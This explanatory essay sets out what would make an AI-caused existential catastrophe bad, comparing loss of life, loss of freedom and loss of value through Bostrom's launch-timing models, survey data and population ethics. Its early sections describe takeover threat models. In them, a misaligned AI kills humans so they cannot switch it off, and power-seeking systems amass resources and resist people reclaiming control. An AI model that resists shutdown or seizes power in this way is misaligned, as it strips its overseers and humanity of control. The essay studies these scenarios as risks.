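# What would make an AI-caused existential catastrophe bad: loss of life, loss of freedom or loss of value

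## What an AI catastrophe could consist of, and six cases to compare

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an event that permanently destroys most of what humanity's future could have been. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the worry that machines might come to dominate people from the novelist Samuel Butler, who alluded to it in 1863, through the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that people might by mistake give a superintelligence goals that lead it to annihilate humanity. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks.

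Most writing on AI-caused existential catastrophe asks whether it could happen, how likely it is and how to prevent it. Moral philosophers also ask what would make it bad. People may die or lose control over their own lives. People who would otherwise have been born may never exist, and a future that could have been very good may turn out mediocre. If an AI killed everyone, all of these losses would occur. In other scenarios only some of them occur, and philosophers disagree about which ones matter and how much. This disagreement has practical consequences, because a measure that lowers the chance of one loss can raise the chance of another. For instance, handing control of AI to a few careful people might make extinction less likely but dictatorship more likely.

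### The standard definitions

The term goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". About a decade later, Bostrom revised the definition so that the extinction has to be "premature" and the potential is "for desirable future development". In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines existential risks more briefly as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential catastrophe as that destruction itself.

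Both definitions include extinction and other outcomes. Ord sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of world that becomes permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) gives an example that shows why defining existential catastrophe as extinction is too narrow. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that agriculture stops for decades and nobody survives. The regime did most of the damage when it took hold, but under the extinction definition the catastrophe would be the eruption.

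Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss. If humanity in this example instead had a slight chance of escape, nobody could know yet whether the loss was permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore propose to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves (2023) refines this proposal in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. The expected value of the future is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. If a flourishing future is worth 100 and life under the regime is worth 0, a takeover that cuts the chance of flourishing from 80% to 1% reduces expected value from 80 to 1. The takeover then counts as a catastrophe even if humanity later escapes. If the regime goes on to remove the last chance of escape, expected value falls from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count that as another existential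 catastrophe, because the remaining expected value is lost.

The definition of an existential catastrophe is strict enough to exclude some of the worst things people have done to each other. Bostrom's 2002 paper classes a "Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" as an extremely horrible but endurable risk, because humanity could eventually recover. Genocide also falls outside the definition, since it destroys one people but humanity as a whole survives. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises the classification on this ground.

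The same definitions cover outcomes that would not look like disasters to the people living through them. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's argument that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilization, anything that locks in the present state is an existential catastrophe. His example is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress, which he compares to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at once, but the long-term result may be catastrophic.

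All of this depends on what "potential" means. Ord deliberately doesn't say how to measure it, though he mentions that it might be the value of the best future still open to humanity, or the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, points to a difficulty with the idea of an open future. A very good future remains open to a totalitarian ruler who could bring it about if he wanted to, in the same sense that jumping out of a window is open to Carlsmith.

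The definitions also leave open, by design, what makes a future good. Bostrom writes "desirable", and Cotton-Barratt and Ord write "value", by which they mean whatever we care about and want in the world. A utilitarian who cares only about happiness can accept that wording, and so can someone who cares most about self-government, or about art and knowledge. They would agree that an existential catastrophe is the loss of most of what matters but could still disagree about whether a given event is one.

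Ord uses "humanity" broadly, according to Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*. He does not intend the word to exclude the value of other animals or of successors to *Homo sapiens*, and he wants it to cover any new kinds of moral agents that arise. In his sense, the death of the last human would not necessarily destroy humanity's potential.

### Extinction, disempowerment and lock-in

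The best-known story of extinction by AI is Bostrom's thought experiment about paperclips, which Kasirzadeh retells. Engineers give a superintelligence the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Even without hating people, the system has a reason to get rid of them, because they might switch it off before it makes more paperclips and because their bodies contain usable material. The story relies on the claims that a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal, including a trivial one, and that most final goals give a system reason to keep itself running and acquire resources. Carlsmith lists some ways such a system might kill people, including using biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or simply disregarding the food, water, air and climate that people need to live.

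Extinction is harder to cause than a disaster that some people survive. People are spread across the world in very different conditions, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction has to explain why no group anywhere would survive and adapt. An existential catastrophe could also be gradual. Kasirzadeh contrasts a sudden takeover with a build-up of smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and the loss of trust in institutions, which weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

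Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of the ability to shape its own future, whether or not anyone dies. Carlsmith describes one route to it, in which companies and governments build AI systems that plan ahead and understand how power would help them. Some of these systems have objectives that their makers did not intend, and almost any objective is easier to reach with more money, computers and influence. So the systems gather power and resist people who try to take it back. If enough of them succeed, people permanently lose control. This need not involve violence, and Carlsmith notes that such a system could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling goods and services that people want. Sienicki and Sienicki add that people might gradually hand over authority until they have no realistic way to reclaim it, even while they stay alive and prosperous.

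Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that nobody can change any more. AI could produce it by making power easier to keep. Past dictators needed informers, police and soldiers, any of whom might defect, but obedient AI systems could do that work instead. Lock-in also has gentler forms that many people might welcome at the time. Ord's examples include a world that permanently adopts a single fundamentalist religion, a world that never recognises some serious injustice, and a world whose people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, without realising how much less valuable the machines are.

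These outcomes overlap. An AI that rules forever has both disempowered humanity and locked in its own rule. A human dictatorship can also lock in a regime, but a few people keep all the power.

### Three distinctions

Suppose that AI systems come to make every important decision. One person objects only because she expects them to decide badly. She thinks the loss of human control is bad because of its effects, and she would have no objection if the decisions turned out well. Another person thinks the loss is bad in itself, since people ought to run their own affairs, so he would object even if the decisions were good. Carlsmith's reasons for calling disempowerment an existential catastrophe mostly concern its effects. He grants that it would do much less harm to the future if the systems that took over tended to create a good one.

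A loss can also be bad for someone or bad impersonally. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. On an impersonal view, an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular. Suppose everyone now alive freely decides to have no children, and they all live long, pleasant lives and are no worse off for the decision. The people who would have come later never exist to miss anything. On a strict person-affecting view, nothing about this is bad, but on an impersonal view it may be an enormous loss. Ord himself has been drawn to the person-affecting answer. The New York Review of Books, reviewing *The Precipice*, quotes his admission that as a younger man he sometimes took comfort in the thought that the destruction of humanity might "not be bad at all", since merely possible people cannot suffer.

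Finally, one can look at what people lose or at how they lose it. If an asteroid killed everyone tomorrow, the same lives and the same future would be lost as in a massacre by AI, but nobody would have been murdered or betrayed. Carlsmith treats how the loss happens as important when he discusses sharing power with AI systems. He writes that sharing power may be the right path for humanity, but that people should choose it deliberately and with full knowledge, rather than have AI systems force it on them. Two worlds with the same government by AI could therefore differ morally if one adopted it by a considered vote and the other got it through a coup.

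It is less clear who would be guilty of the betrayal. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that an AI system can behave catastrophically without malevolent intent, and it is doubtful whether such a system could betray anyone. But its developers could certainly betray people by releasing it in full knowledge of the danger.

### Three accounts of the badness

On a welfare-based account, a catastrophe is bad because of how it affects the well-being of present or possible individuals. On a freedom-based account, it is bad because people lose options, self-government or independence from a master. Philosophers call the lack of such independence domination. People are dominated when another agent has the power to interfere in their choices and they do not control that power, even if the agent never uses it. On a value-based account, a catastrophe is bad because the future is worth much less than it could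 have been, regardless of who is affected.

A person can hold more than one of the three accounts. Someone who believes that well-being is the only thing of value, and who adds it up over everyone who will ever live, holds both a welfare-based and a value-based account. The two accounts differ when a defender of welfare takes a person-affecting view, or when a defender of value also counts things like beauty, knowledge or the survival of a culture.

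Freedom is harder to place because it can appear in any of the three. Some people treat it as part of living well. In the Human Development Report that contains Ord's *Existential risks to humanity* (2020), the United Nations Development Programme says it ranks countries by whether people have "the freedom and opportunity to live the lives they value". Freedom can also be one of the things that make a future valuable, alongside happiness; Greaves allows that a large enough loss of value other than welfare could in principle make an event an existential catastrophe. Or it can be something people are entitled to, whatever its value. Suppose a stranger would manage a woman's savings better than she does. If he takes them over without asking, he wrongs her even if she ends up richer.

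If freedom is one part of welfare, or one of many valuable features of the future, then enough health, comfort and friendship might make up for its loss. If freedom is instead something a person has a claim to, she can refuse that compensation, and the size of the offer does not settle whether anyone may override her refusal.

One can also oppose disempowerment without a freedom-based account. Carlsmith, for example, wants people to avoid losing control before they are mature enough to understand what is at stake and choose wisely, but he says he is not asserting a deep human right to power over AI.

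### Six cases

Realistic scenarios mix several losses, and on most of them the accounts agree. The cases in the table pull the losses apart.

| Case | What happens |
|---|---|
| Sudden extinction | AI kills everyone quickly, and no conscious being takes humanity's place. |
| Flourishing successors | AI kills off humanity, and conscious AIs with very good lives take its place. |
| Comfortable captivity | An AI with aims of its own rules for good and keeps humans alive, healthy and content. |
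| AI-backed dictatorship | A few people rule everyone else for good through AI that obeys them. |
| Benevolent guardian | A superintelligence aligned with humanity could overrule anyone, and does so only for good reasons. |
| Modest future | People stay free, happy and safe on Earth, and never attempt anything larger. |

An AI is aligned when its goals fit the wishes or interests of those it serves, and three of the cases differ in whom the AI serves. The guardian serves humanity's interests. The AI behind the dictatorship serves the rulers' wishes. In comfortable captivity, the AI pursues its own aims, which happen to allow the captives good health. Sudden extinction and flourishing successors involve the same killing but differ in what follows. In the modest future, there is a limit on what people ever try to do, but no killing and no ruler.

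The facts in each line are stipulated. A reader may well doubt that an AI with its own aims would go on keeping people content, or that a superintelligence would overrule them only for good reasons. Those doubts are about how likely a case is, not how bad it would be if it happened exactly as described.

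## Loss of life: the harm to people alive now

A sudden extinction would kill all of the roughly eight billion people now alive. Almost everyone agrees that this would be terrible, but philosophers disagree about why. The answer affects how much risk people could reasonably accept from AI, since people also die without it.

### Why death harms the person who dies

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death cannot harm the person who dies, because it has not come while she exists, and she no longer exists to suffer from it once it has. The usual reply is the deprivation account, which Thomas Nagel defended in his essay *Death* (1970). On this account, death is bad for a person because it takes away the good life she would otherwise have had. To measure the harm, we compare her actual life with the life she would have lived had she not died then. A woman who dies at 30 and would have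 lived happily to 80 loses fifty good years. Her death would take nothing good from her if those years would have been nothing but agony.

A painless death can still be a harm in this sense. An AI that killed everyone painlessly in their sleep would take away as many years of life as one that used a slow disease, though the disease would also cause suffering.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) estimates that people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If all eight billion died, they would therefore lose about 320 billion years of life. About 170,000 people die every day, and at that rate eight billion deaths would take around 129 years. Most people who die now are old or ill, but extinction would also kill every healthy child.

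On the deprivation account, the total harm is the sum of each person's loss, with no extra weight for the fact that everyone dies together and nobody remains. Someone who thinks the end of humanity is worse than the sum of eight billion deaths needs a further reason.

### The wrong of killing

Counting lost years also leaves out the wrong done to each victim. Suppose one murderer kills a man of 90 who had a year to live, and another kills a woman of 20 who had sixty. Few people would call the first murder sixty times less wrong. Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), explains this by the respect we owe to persons, which doesn't diminish as they age. If developers recklessly released an AI system that killed everyone, they would have wronged each victim, however few years that victim had left.

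Elizabeth Finneron-Burns develops a related idea in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), starting from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. On this view, an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it is one somebody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of its effects on individuals, and they can't combine many small complaints to outweigh one large one.

Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent future people from existing, end rational life and civilization, bring pain or early death to existing people, and cause them psychological harm such as dread and despair. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, because people who never exist have no complaint and the loss of civilization matters only through its effects on actual people. So a massacre by AI would wrong everyone it killed, but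 the extinction described earlier, in which everyone happily chooses to have no children, would wrong no one.

Contractualism and the deprivation account both concern only actual people here, but they differ on risk. A gamble might give people more years of life on average, but under contractualism an individual could still reasonably reject it, for instance because she has a lot to lose and never agreed to it.

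### How much risk would longer lives justify?

On the deprivation account, dying of old age is also a harm if medicine could have given the person more good years. In his paper, Bostrom asks what follows if superintelligence could provide that medicine. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, and compares humanity to a patient with fatal heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation but would also be in danger without it.

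Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. Bostrom assumes that if the launch succeeds, rejuvenation treatments will keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

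Let x be the probability of failure. A launch gives each person a chance of 1 − x of living another 1,400 years, so it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x can be as high as about 97%. If success brought 60 more years instead of 1,400, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and x would have to be below a third.

Life after a successful launch might also be better. If each year were twice as good, Bostrom would count it as two years, and the condition would become (1 − x) × 2 × 1,400 > 40. The table gives the highest risk at which a launch still increases the expected amount of good life.

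| Remaining years after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

These figures show when a launch raises an average. Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97% risk, and writes that his analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

### The best time to launch

People could also delay the launch while safety research makes it less dangerous. Bostrom's next model calculates the launch date that maximizes existing people's life expectancy. In the model, people die at a constant rate of 1 in 40 per year before the launch and 1 in 1,400 per year after a successful one. Safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year, but some people die before they can benefit.

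If r is the continuous rate at which the risk shrinks, Bostrom's formula implies that the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and this threshold is about 19%. A 50% risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far. A 5% risk is already below the threshold, so the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. Faster research lowers the threshold, but the risk also reaches it sooner. If research halves the risk every year, the threshold is about 3%, and a 50% risk reaches it in only 3.9 years. If research removes just 1% of the risk each year, the threshold rises to about 69%. Launching immediately is then best even at a 50% risk, because more people would die during the wait than the slow research could be expected to save.

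In one version of the model, Bostrom discounts the future, giving a year less weight the further away it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching then falls from 97% to about 44%. The original result therefore depends heavily on giving full weight to years many centuries away.

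He also considers that extra years may matter less to someone who already expects a very long life. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. The table shows how these changes affect the best delay when research cuts the risk by 10% a year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Model | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
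|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With life twice as good after success | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With extra years mattering less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Even the most cautious choice in this model, the 8.4-year wait in the last row, leaves about a 20% chance that the launch kills everyone, down from 50%.

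In a more detailed version, safety research goes fastest just after a system is ready for use, because researchers can then study the system itself. Bostrom therefore favours developing the system quickly and pausing before its full release. The best pause often lasts months or a few years. If researchers can also test the system, it is best to launch sooner when it passes and later when it keeps failing.

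Giving priority to the worse off usually favors launching superintelligence sooner. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them would die before a safer one. A policy that gives their interests extra weight would accept more risk to help them in time. The conclusion reverses if a life is complete at around seventy and further years add little. On that view, the old have little to gain, while a premature launch could deprive the young of a normal lifespan. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that old age seems less worth having mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

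### Testing the premises

The simplest model's result depends mostly on its assumption about longevity. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infectious diseases. But an AI could be safe without quickly curing ageing, and if it added only 20 years of life, the limit would be a third.

The model also assumes that everyone who survives the launch lives well. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter objected that AI could instead leave large numbers of people in inescapable servitude, especially if powerful people aligned it with themselves. Suppose that nobody dies in the launch, but there is a chance s that everyone spends the next 1,400 years in servitude, with each year as bad as a normal year is good. The launch is then better than 40 ordinary years only if (1 − 2s) × 1,400 > 40, so s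 must be below about 49%. The limit would be lower if the servitude were worse.

The choice between "now" and "never" is also too narrow. Adding a launch date only partly fixes this, because people might extend their lives without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90% within five years. In his model of a system that is ready today and carries a 50% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years under ordinary death rates, and 6.3 years if death rates before the launch drop to the level he expects after it. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, the pause grows to 14.9 years.

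Another commenter proposed cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, as a better gamble than a dangerous launch. In the forum discussion, Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile. But he thought few people would choose cryonics, and he noted that progress against ageing has been slow. He added that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill many people while they waited. Whether delay is attractive therefore depends on how likely these alternatives are to work, and his main models don't include that probability.

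In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that most people would want the gamble. If they were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for a life of 1,000 years, he expects that most would find the question absurd rather than name a figure. This is a guess rather than a survey result, but Bostrom's calculation doesn't show that people would accept the gamble either.

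The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar point, objecting that the surgery comparison left no place for the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to work out the odds. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle who may act on the result. A patient can avoid the risks of heart surgery by refusing it, while a launch would put everyone at risk, including those who refused. Even if a majority voted for a launch, a contractualist would still have to address the minority's complaints.

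The distribution of gains and losses also matters. Bostrom notes that x, the chance that everyone dies, can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. His simplest formula therefore gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of 97% of people, if the survivors get 1,400 years each. Most people would think it monstrous to kill 97 people out of every 100 so that the other three could live for centuries.

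Bostrom has answered that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even when the numbers are the same, and that the lottery would leave people very unequal. The first part of this answer seems right, but it relies on the wrongness of killing, which the formula does not include. It also raises the question of whether a developer who knowingly launches a system with a large chance of killing everyone is merely letting technology advance.

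### What existing people want for others

Besides their own years of life, many people alive now care about their children growing up and the world continuing after they die. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out in its effect on when people would want a launch. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but a young man may want an earlier one to save his parents.

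This analysis leaves out people's wish that humanity should survive. Häggström points out that it excludes his own concern for future generations. Kulveit objected that ordinary people want the world not to end, and Bostrom replied that this belonged in a separate study of how to minimise existential risk. But a person-affecting view can already count such wishes. If getting what one wants is part of a good life, extinction harms anyone who wants humanity to continue, in addition to the years of life they lose.

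One can add this wish to Bostrom's inequality. Suppose that humanity's survival after her death is worth as much to her as w extra years of her own life, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence. A launch is then worthwhile for her if

(1 − x) × (1,400 + w) > 40 + w.

If w is 40, so that the wish matters as much to her as all her remaining years, the highest acceptable risk is still about 94%, because the prospect of 1,400 years outweighs even a wish that strong. With a 3% discount rate, valuing humanity's survival as much as her remaining life, or about 18 discounted years, lowers the limit from 44% to about 28%. Counting people's wishes therefore makes a moderate difference, unless they care far more about humanity's survival than about their own.

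Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, objected to the person-affecting approach in the forum discussion. He said the paper assumes indifference to human extinction as long as everyone alive gets to live happily. He compared this to analysing what someone should do if they wanted to stay alive and didn't mind killing others. He argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on very small chances of immortality, in which case humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also thought that governments plainly care about future people, since they plan for climate change and the storage of nuclear waste.

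Bostrom answered that he regards the person-affecting view as one possible part of a more complex view, not as the whole truth. He also thought that governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. But a government can spend most of its money on living people and still regard human extinction as a disaster.

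Habryka's comparison with a killer is unfair to people who hold a person-affecting view out of concern for others, since they give every existing person's life full weight. But he is right that the view greatly affects the result. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. Bostrom's earlier work, which counted future people, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

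### The six cases

If a catastrophe is bad only because existing people lose years of good life, sudden human extinction is equally bad whether or not flourishing AIs succeed humanity. The same eight billion people die in both cases, and the AIs' later happiness does not compensate them. Counting killing as a further wrong makes both cases worse by the same amount.

Comfortable captivity is very different because the captives stay healthy and content, and they may live for centuries if the AI also cures ageing. In Bostrom's simplest model, this would count as a successful launch. He remarks that, on his assumptions, the tolerable probability of a misaligned superintelligence might be as high as 100%, because it would not necessarily kill everyone. The captives have lost their power over the future, but on this account that loss matters only if it makes their lives shorter or less happy.

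On this account, an AI-backed dictatorship is bad if the rulers kill their subjects or make them miserable. There is little wrong with it if the subjects live well, even though they can never remove their rulers. The benevolent guardian would also probably be better than the present, since it could protect people from disease and violence.

The modest future is harder to judge, because the deprivation account compares people's lives with the lives they could otherwise have had. Nobody is killed in this case, but if people decide never to build superintelligence and die after another 40 years, when a successful launch would have given them 1,400, each of them loses 1,360 years. On this account, comfortable captivity with 1,400 good years would then be better than a free life with 40. Someone who prefers the free life has to value something other than how long and happy the lives of people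 alive now are.

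## Loss of future lives: people who would never exist

If only people alive now count, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone is almost as bad as one that kills everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit disputed this at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked whether the difference in badness is greater between peace and the first war or between the two wars.

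With today's population, a war that killed 99% of people would kill about 7.9 billion, and extinction would add another 80 million deaths. Parfit thought the difference between the 99% war and extinction was far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because survivors could rebuild. He expected most people to think the opposite. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

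### What most people think

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's question to members of the British public. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe, and 99% with 80% to make recovery more believable. Participants who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst were then asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. Only 23% chose the second, and most chose the first, as Parfit had expected.

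Other participants saw versions in which the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, or made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third version, participants were asked to consider the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover unless everyone died. In a utopian version, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. In all, 1,251 British people took part. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and gave two of the versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows how many judged that the gap between 80% and 100% was greater.

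| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The reminder roughly doubled the share in both countries, which supports the claim that people neglect the long term. The evidence that they concentrate on the victims is weaker, because the effect of the sterility version was not statistically significant in the United States. The utopian version can't show how much weight people gave to the happy lives it described, because it also guaranteed a full recovery and mentioned that extinction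 would destroy all human knowledge and culture.

After the reminder, half of the British participants and most of the Americans still thought the first 80% of deaths made the greater difference. Some of them may doubt that people who never exist lose anything. In a separate American survey, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral.

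More recent surveys also found that most people think extinction would be bad without giving it the priority that Parfit's view suggests. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 66% to 70% of participants in American and Chinese samples thought extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. Fewer than 10% thought it would be good, and the rest thought it would be neither. Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth of eight social priorities, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% before prevention should come first.

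Coleman and colleagues then asked some participants to think first about a threat to a city of one million people. This lowered the median threshold from 20% to 9.5% but did not change how those participants ranked extinction against other problems. They apparently did not set their priorities by calculating probability and harm. These answers show what people believe, but whether those beliefs are right depends on the arguments.

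### Going extinct and being extinct

People who agree that the deaths would be terrible can still disagree about whether humanity's absence afterwards would be bad. On *equivalence views*, how bad extinction is depends entirely on how it comes about. Contractualism, described earlier, leads to a view of this kind. So does the philosopher Jan Narveson's position, which favours making people happy but is neutral about creating additional happy people.

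On *further-loss views*, extinction is bad both because people die and because humanity no longer exists afterwards. The further loss may be the happiness of people who would have lived later, or something other than welfare, such as science and art left unfinished. On *pro-extinctionist views*, a world without humans would be better than one in which humanity continues. Most people who hold these views oppose killing anyone and would have humanity die out by no longer having children.

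If a superintelligence killed everyone, defenders of all three kinds of view would condemn the killing, though pro-extinctionists would consider the world afterwards an improvement. They would disagree more if the superintelligence instead used honest arguments to persuade people not to have children, leading to the happy, childless last generation described earlier. Defenders of an equivalence view would see nothing bad in that, those of a further-loss view could see an immense loss, and pro-extinctionists would welcome it.

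A defender of an equivalence view can still regard the last 1% of deaths as especially bad. People who know that everyone is dying can't take comfort in the thought that their children or their work will outlast them, and their despair adds to the suffering. But there would be no such despair if an AI killed everyone without warning.

### The argument from the total view

The best-known further-loss view is the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if it contains more well-being in total. The argument that extinction would be an enormous loss has four premises:

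1. If humanity avoids extinction, an enormous number of people could live in the future.
2. Their lives would be good on balance.
3. A good life makes the world better even if the person would otherwise never have existed.
4. The value of these lives adds up, however many there are and whenever people live them.

The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that if humanity lasted another ten million years at a stable population, with 100-year lifespans, about 500 trillion people would live. That is more than 60,000 times the number alive today. On these figures, killing the last 1% of people in Parfit's comparison would mean the loss of far more lives, including future ones, than killing the first 99%, provided that the survivors would otherwise have recovered.

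Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own. He estimates that it contains about 10¹³ stars. A computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷ operations a second. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds at a time, for a total of 10³⁸ across the supercluster. If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. Even if only biological people count, at ten billion per star, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

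Bostrom argues that a utilitarian should accept delay to reduce the risk of extinction, even though these numbers seem to favor hurrying, because a delay shortens the future only slightly, while extinction would end it. Suppose humanity could use the stars for a billion years. Raising the risk of extinction by one percentage point then shortens the expected future by 1%, or ten million years. Bostrom therefore says that cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. In his 2026 models, which count only people who already exist, the best delays are mostly months or years long.

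His figure depends on humanity becoming very safe later on. Suppose humanity instead faces a 20% risk of extinction at the start of every century, forever. If it survives this century's risk, it can expect to last five centuries, including the present one. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth 1% of five centuries, or five years. For the expected future to reach a billion years, the risk has to fall to about one in ten million per century. Spreading to many stars might make humanity that safe, but that prediction is not part of the total view.

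### Is a life never lived a loss?

Philosophers divide most clearly over the premise that a good life makes the world better even if the person would otherwise never have existed. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, examines a defence of this premise by Jeff McMahan. McMahan uses a case from Jonathan Glover in which everyone can take a pill that makes them better off but sterile. He thinks the outcome would be worse if everyone took it and no one else were born. Since every living person would gain, the explanation has to involve the people who would otherwise have lived.

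McMahan believes that these possible people matter for their own sakes, not only as contributors to a total. He thinks a happy life benefits the person who lives it, although he denies that existing is better for her than never existing. Roberts agrees that possible people matter and that a happy life is a benefit, but she argues that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. So a child being born into avoidable misery counts against an outcome, but a happy child never being born does not.

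Most people think it is wrong to create a child whose life will be nothing but misery, but not wrong to decide against having a happy child. Philosophers call this pair of judgments the asymmetry. McMahan argues that if the misery is a reason against creating one child, the happiness should be a reason for creating the other. Roberts's principle would explain the asymmetry by giving a reason to treat the two cases differently.

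McMahan also imagines that we could populate a distant planet. Many of the new people would have good lives, and a much smaller number would have lives worse than no life at all. If the misery counts against populating the planet and the happiness counts for nothing, it seems we must leave the planet empty however few people would suffer, a conclusion McMahan finds absurd.

Roberts replies that we should consider the prospects of each possible person. Everyone who might live on the planet has a high chance of a good life and a low chance of a bad one. She compares populating the planet to a parent's gamble that will probably improve a child's life greatly but might ruin it. The gamble can be permissible even if it turns out badly, so populating the planet can be too.

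The comparison is imperfect because the parent's child already exists and would have a poor life if the parent did nothing, whereas people who are never created don't need rescuing. Roberts's reply also uses the chance of happiness to help justify the project, which seems to give happiness some moral weight after all.

Another problem with her position is that it began as neutral about extinction but comes close to pro-extinctionism, at least when ranking outcomes. She accepts that a planet with some miserable people on it is worse than an empty one, even though the choice was permissible. The same reasoning applies to humanity's future, which will almost certainly contain some people whose lives are worse than nothing. If the happiness of future people cannot make up for this, a painless end to humanity would leave the world better, apart from its effects on people already alive.

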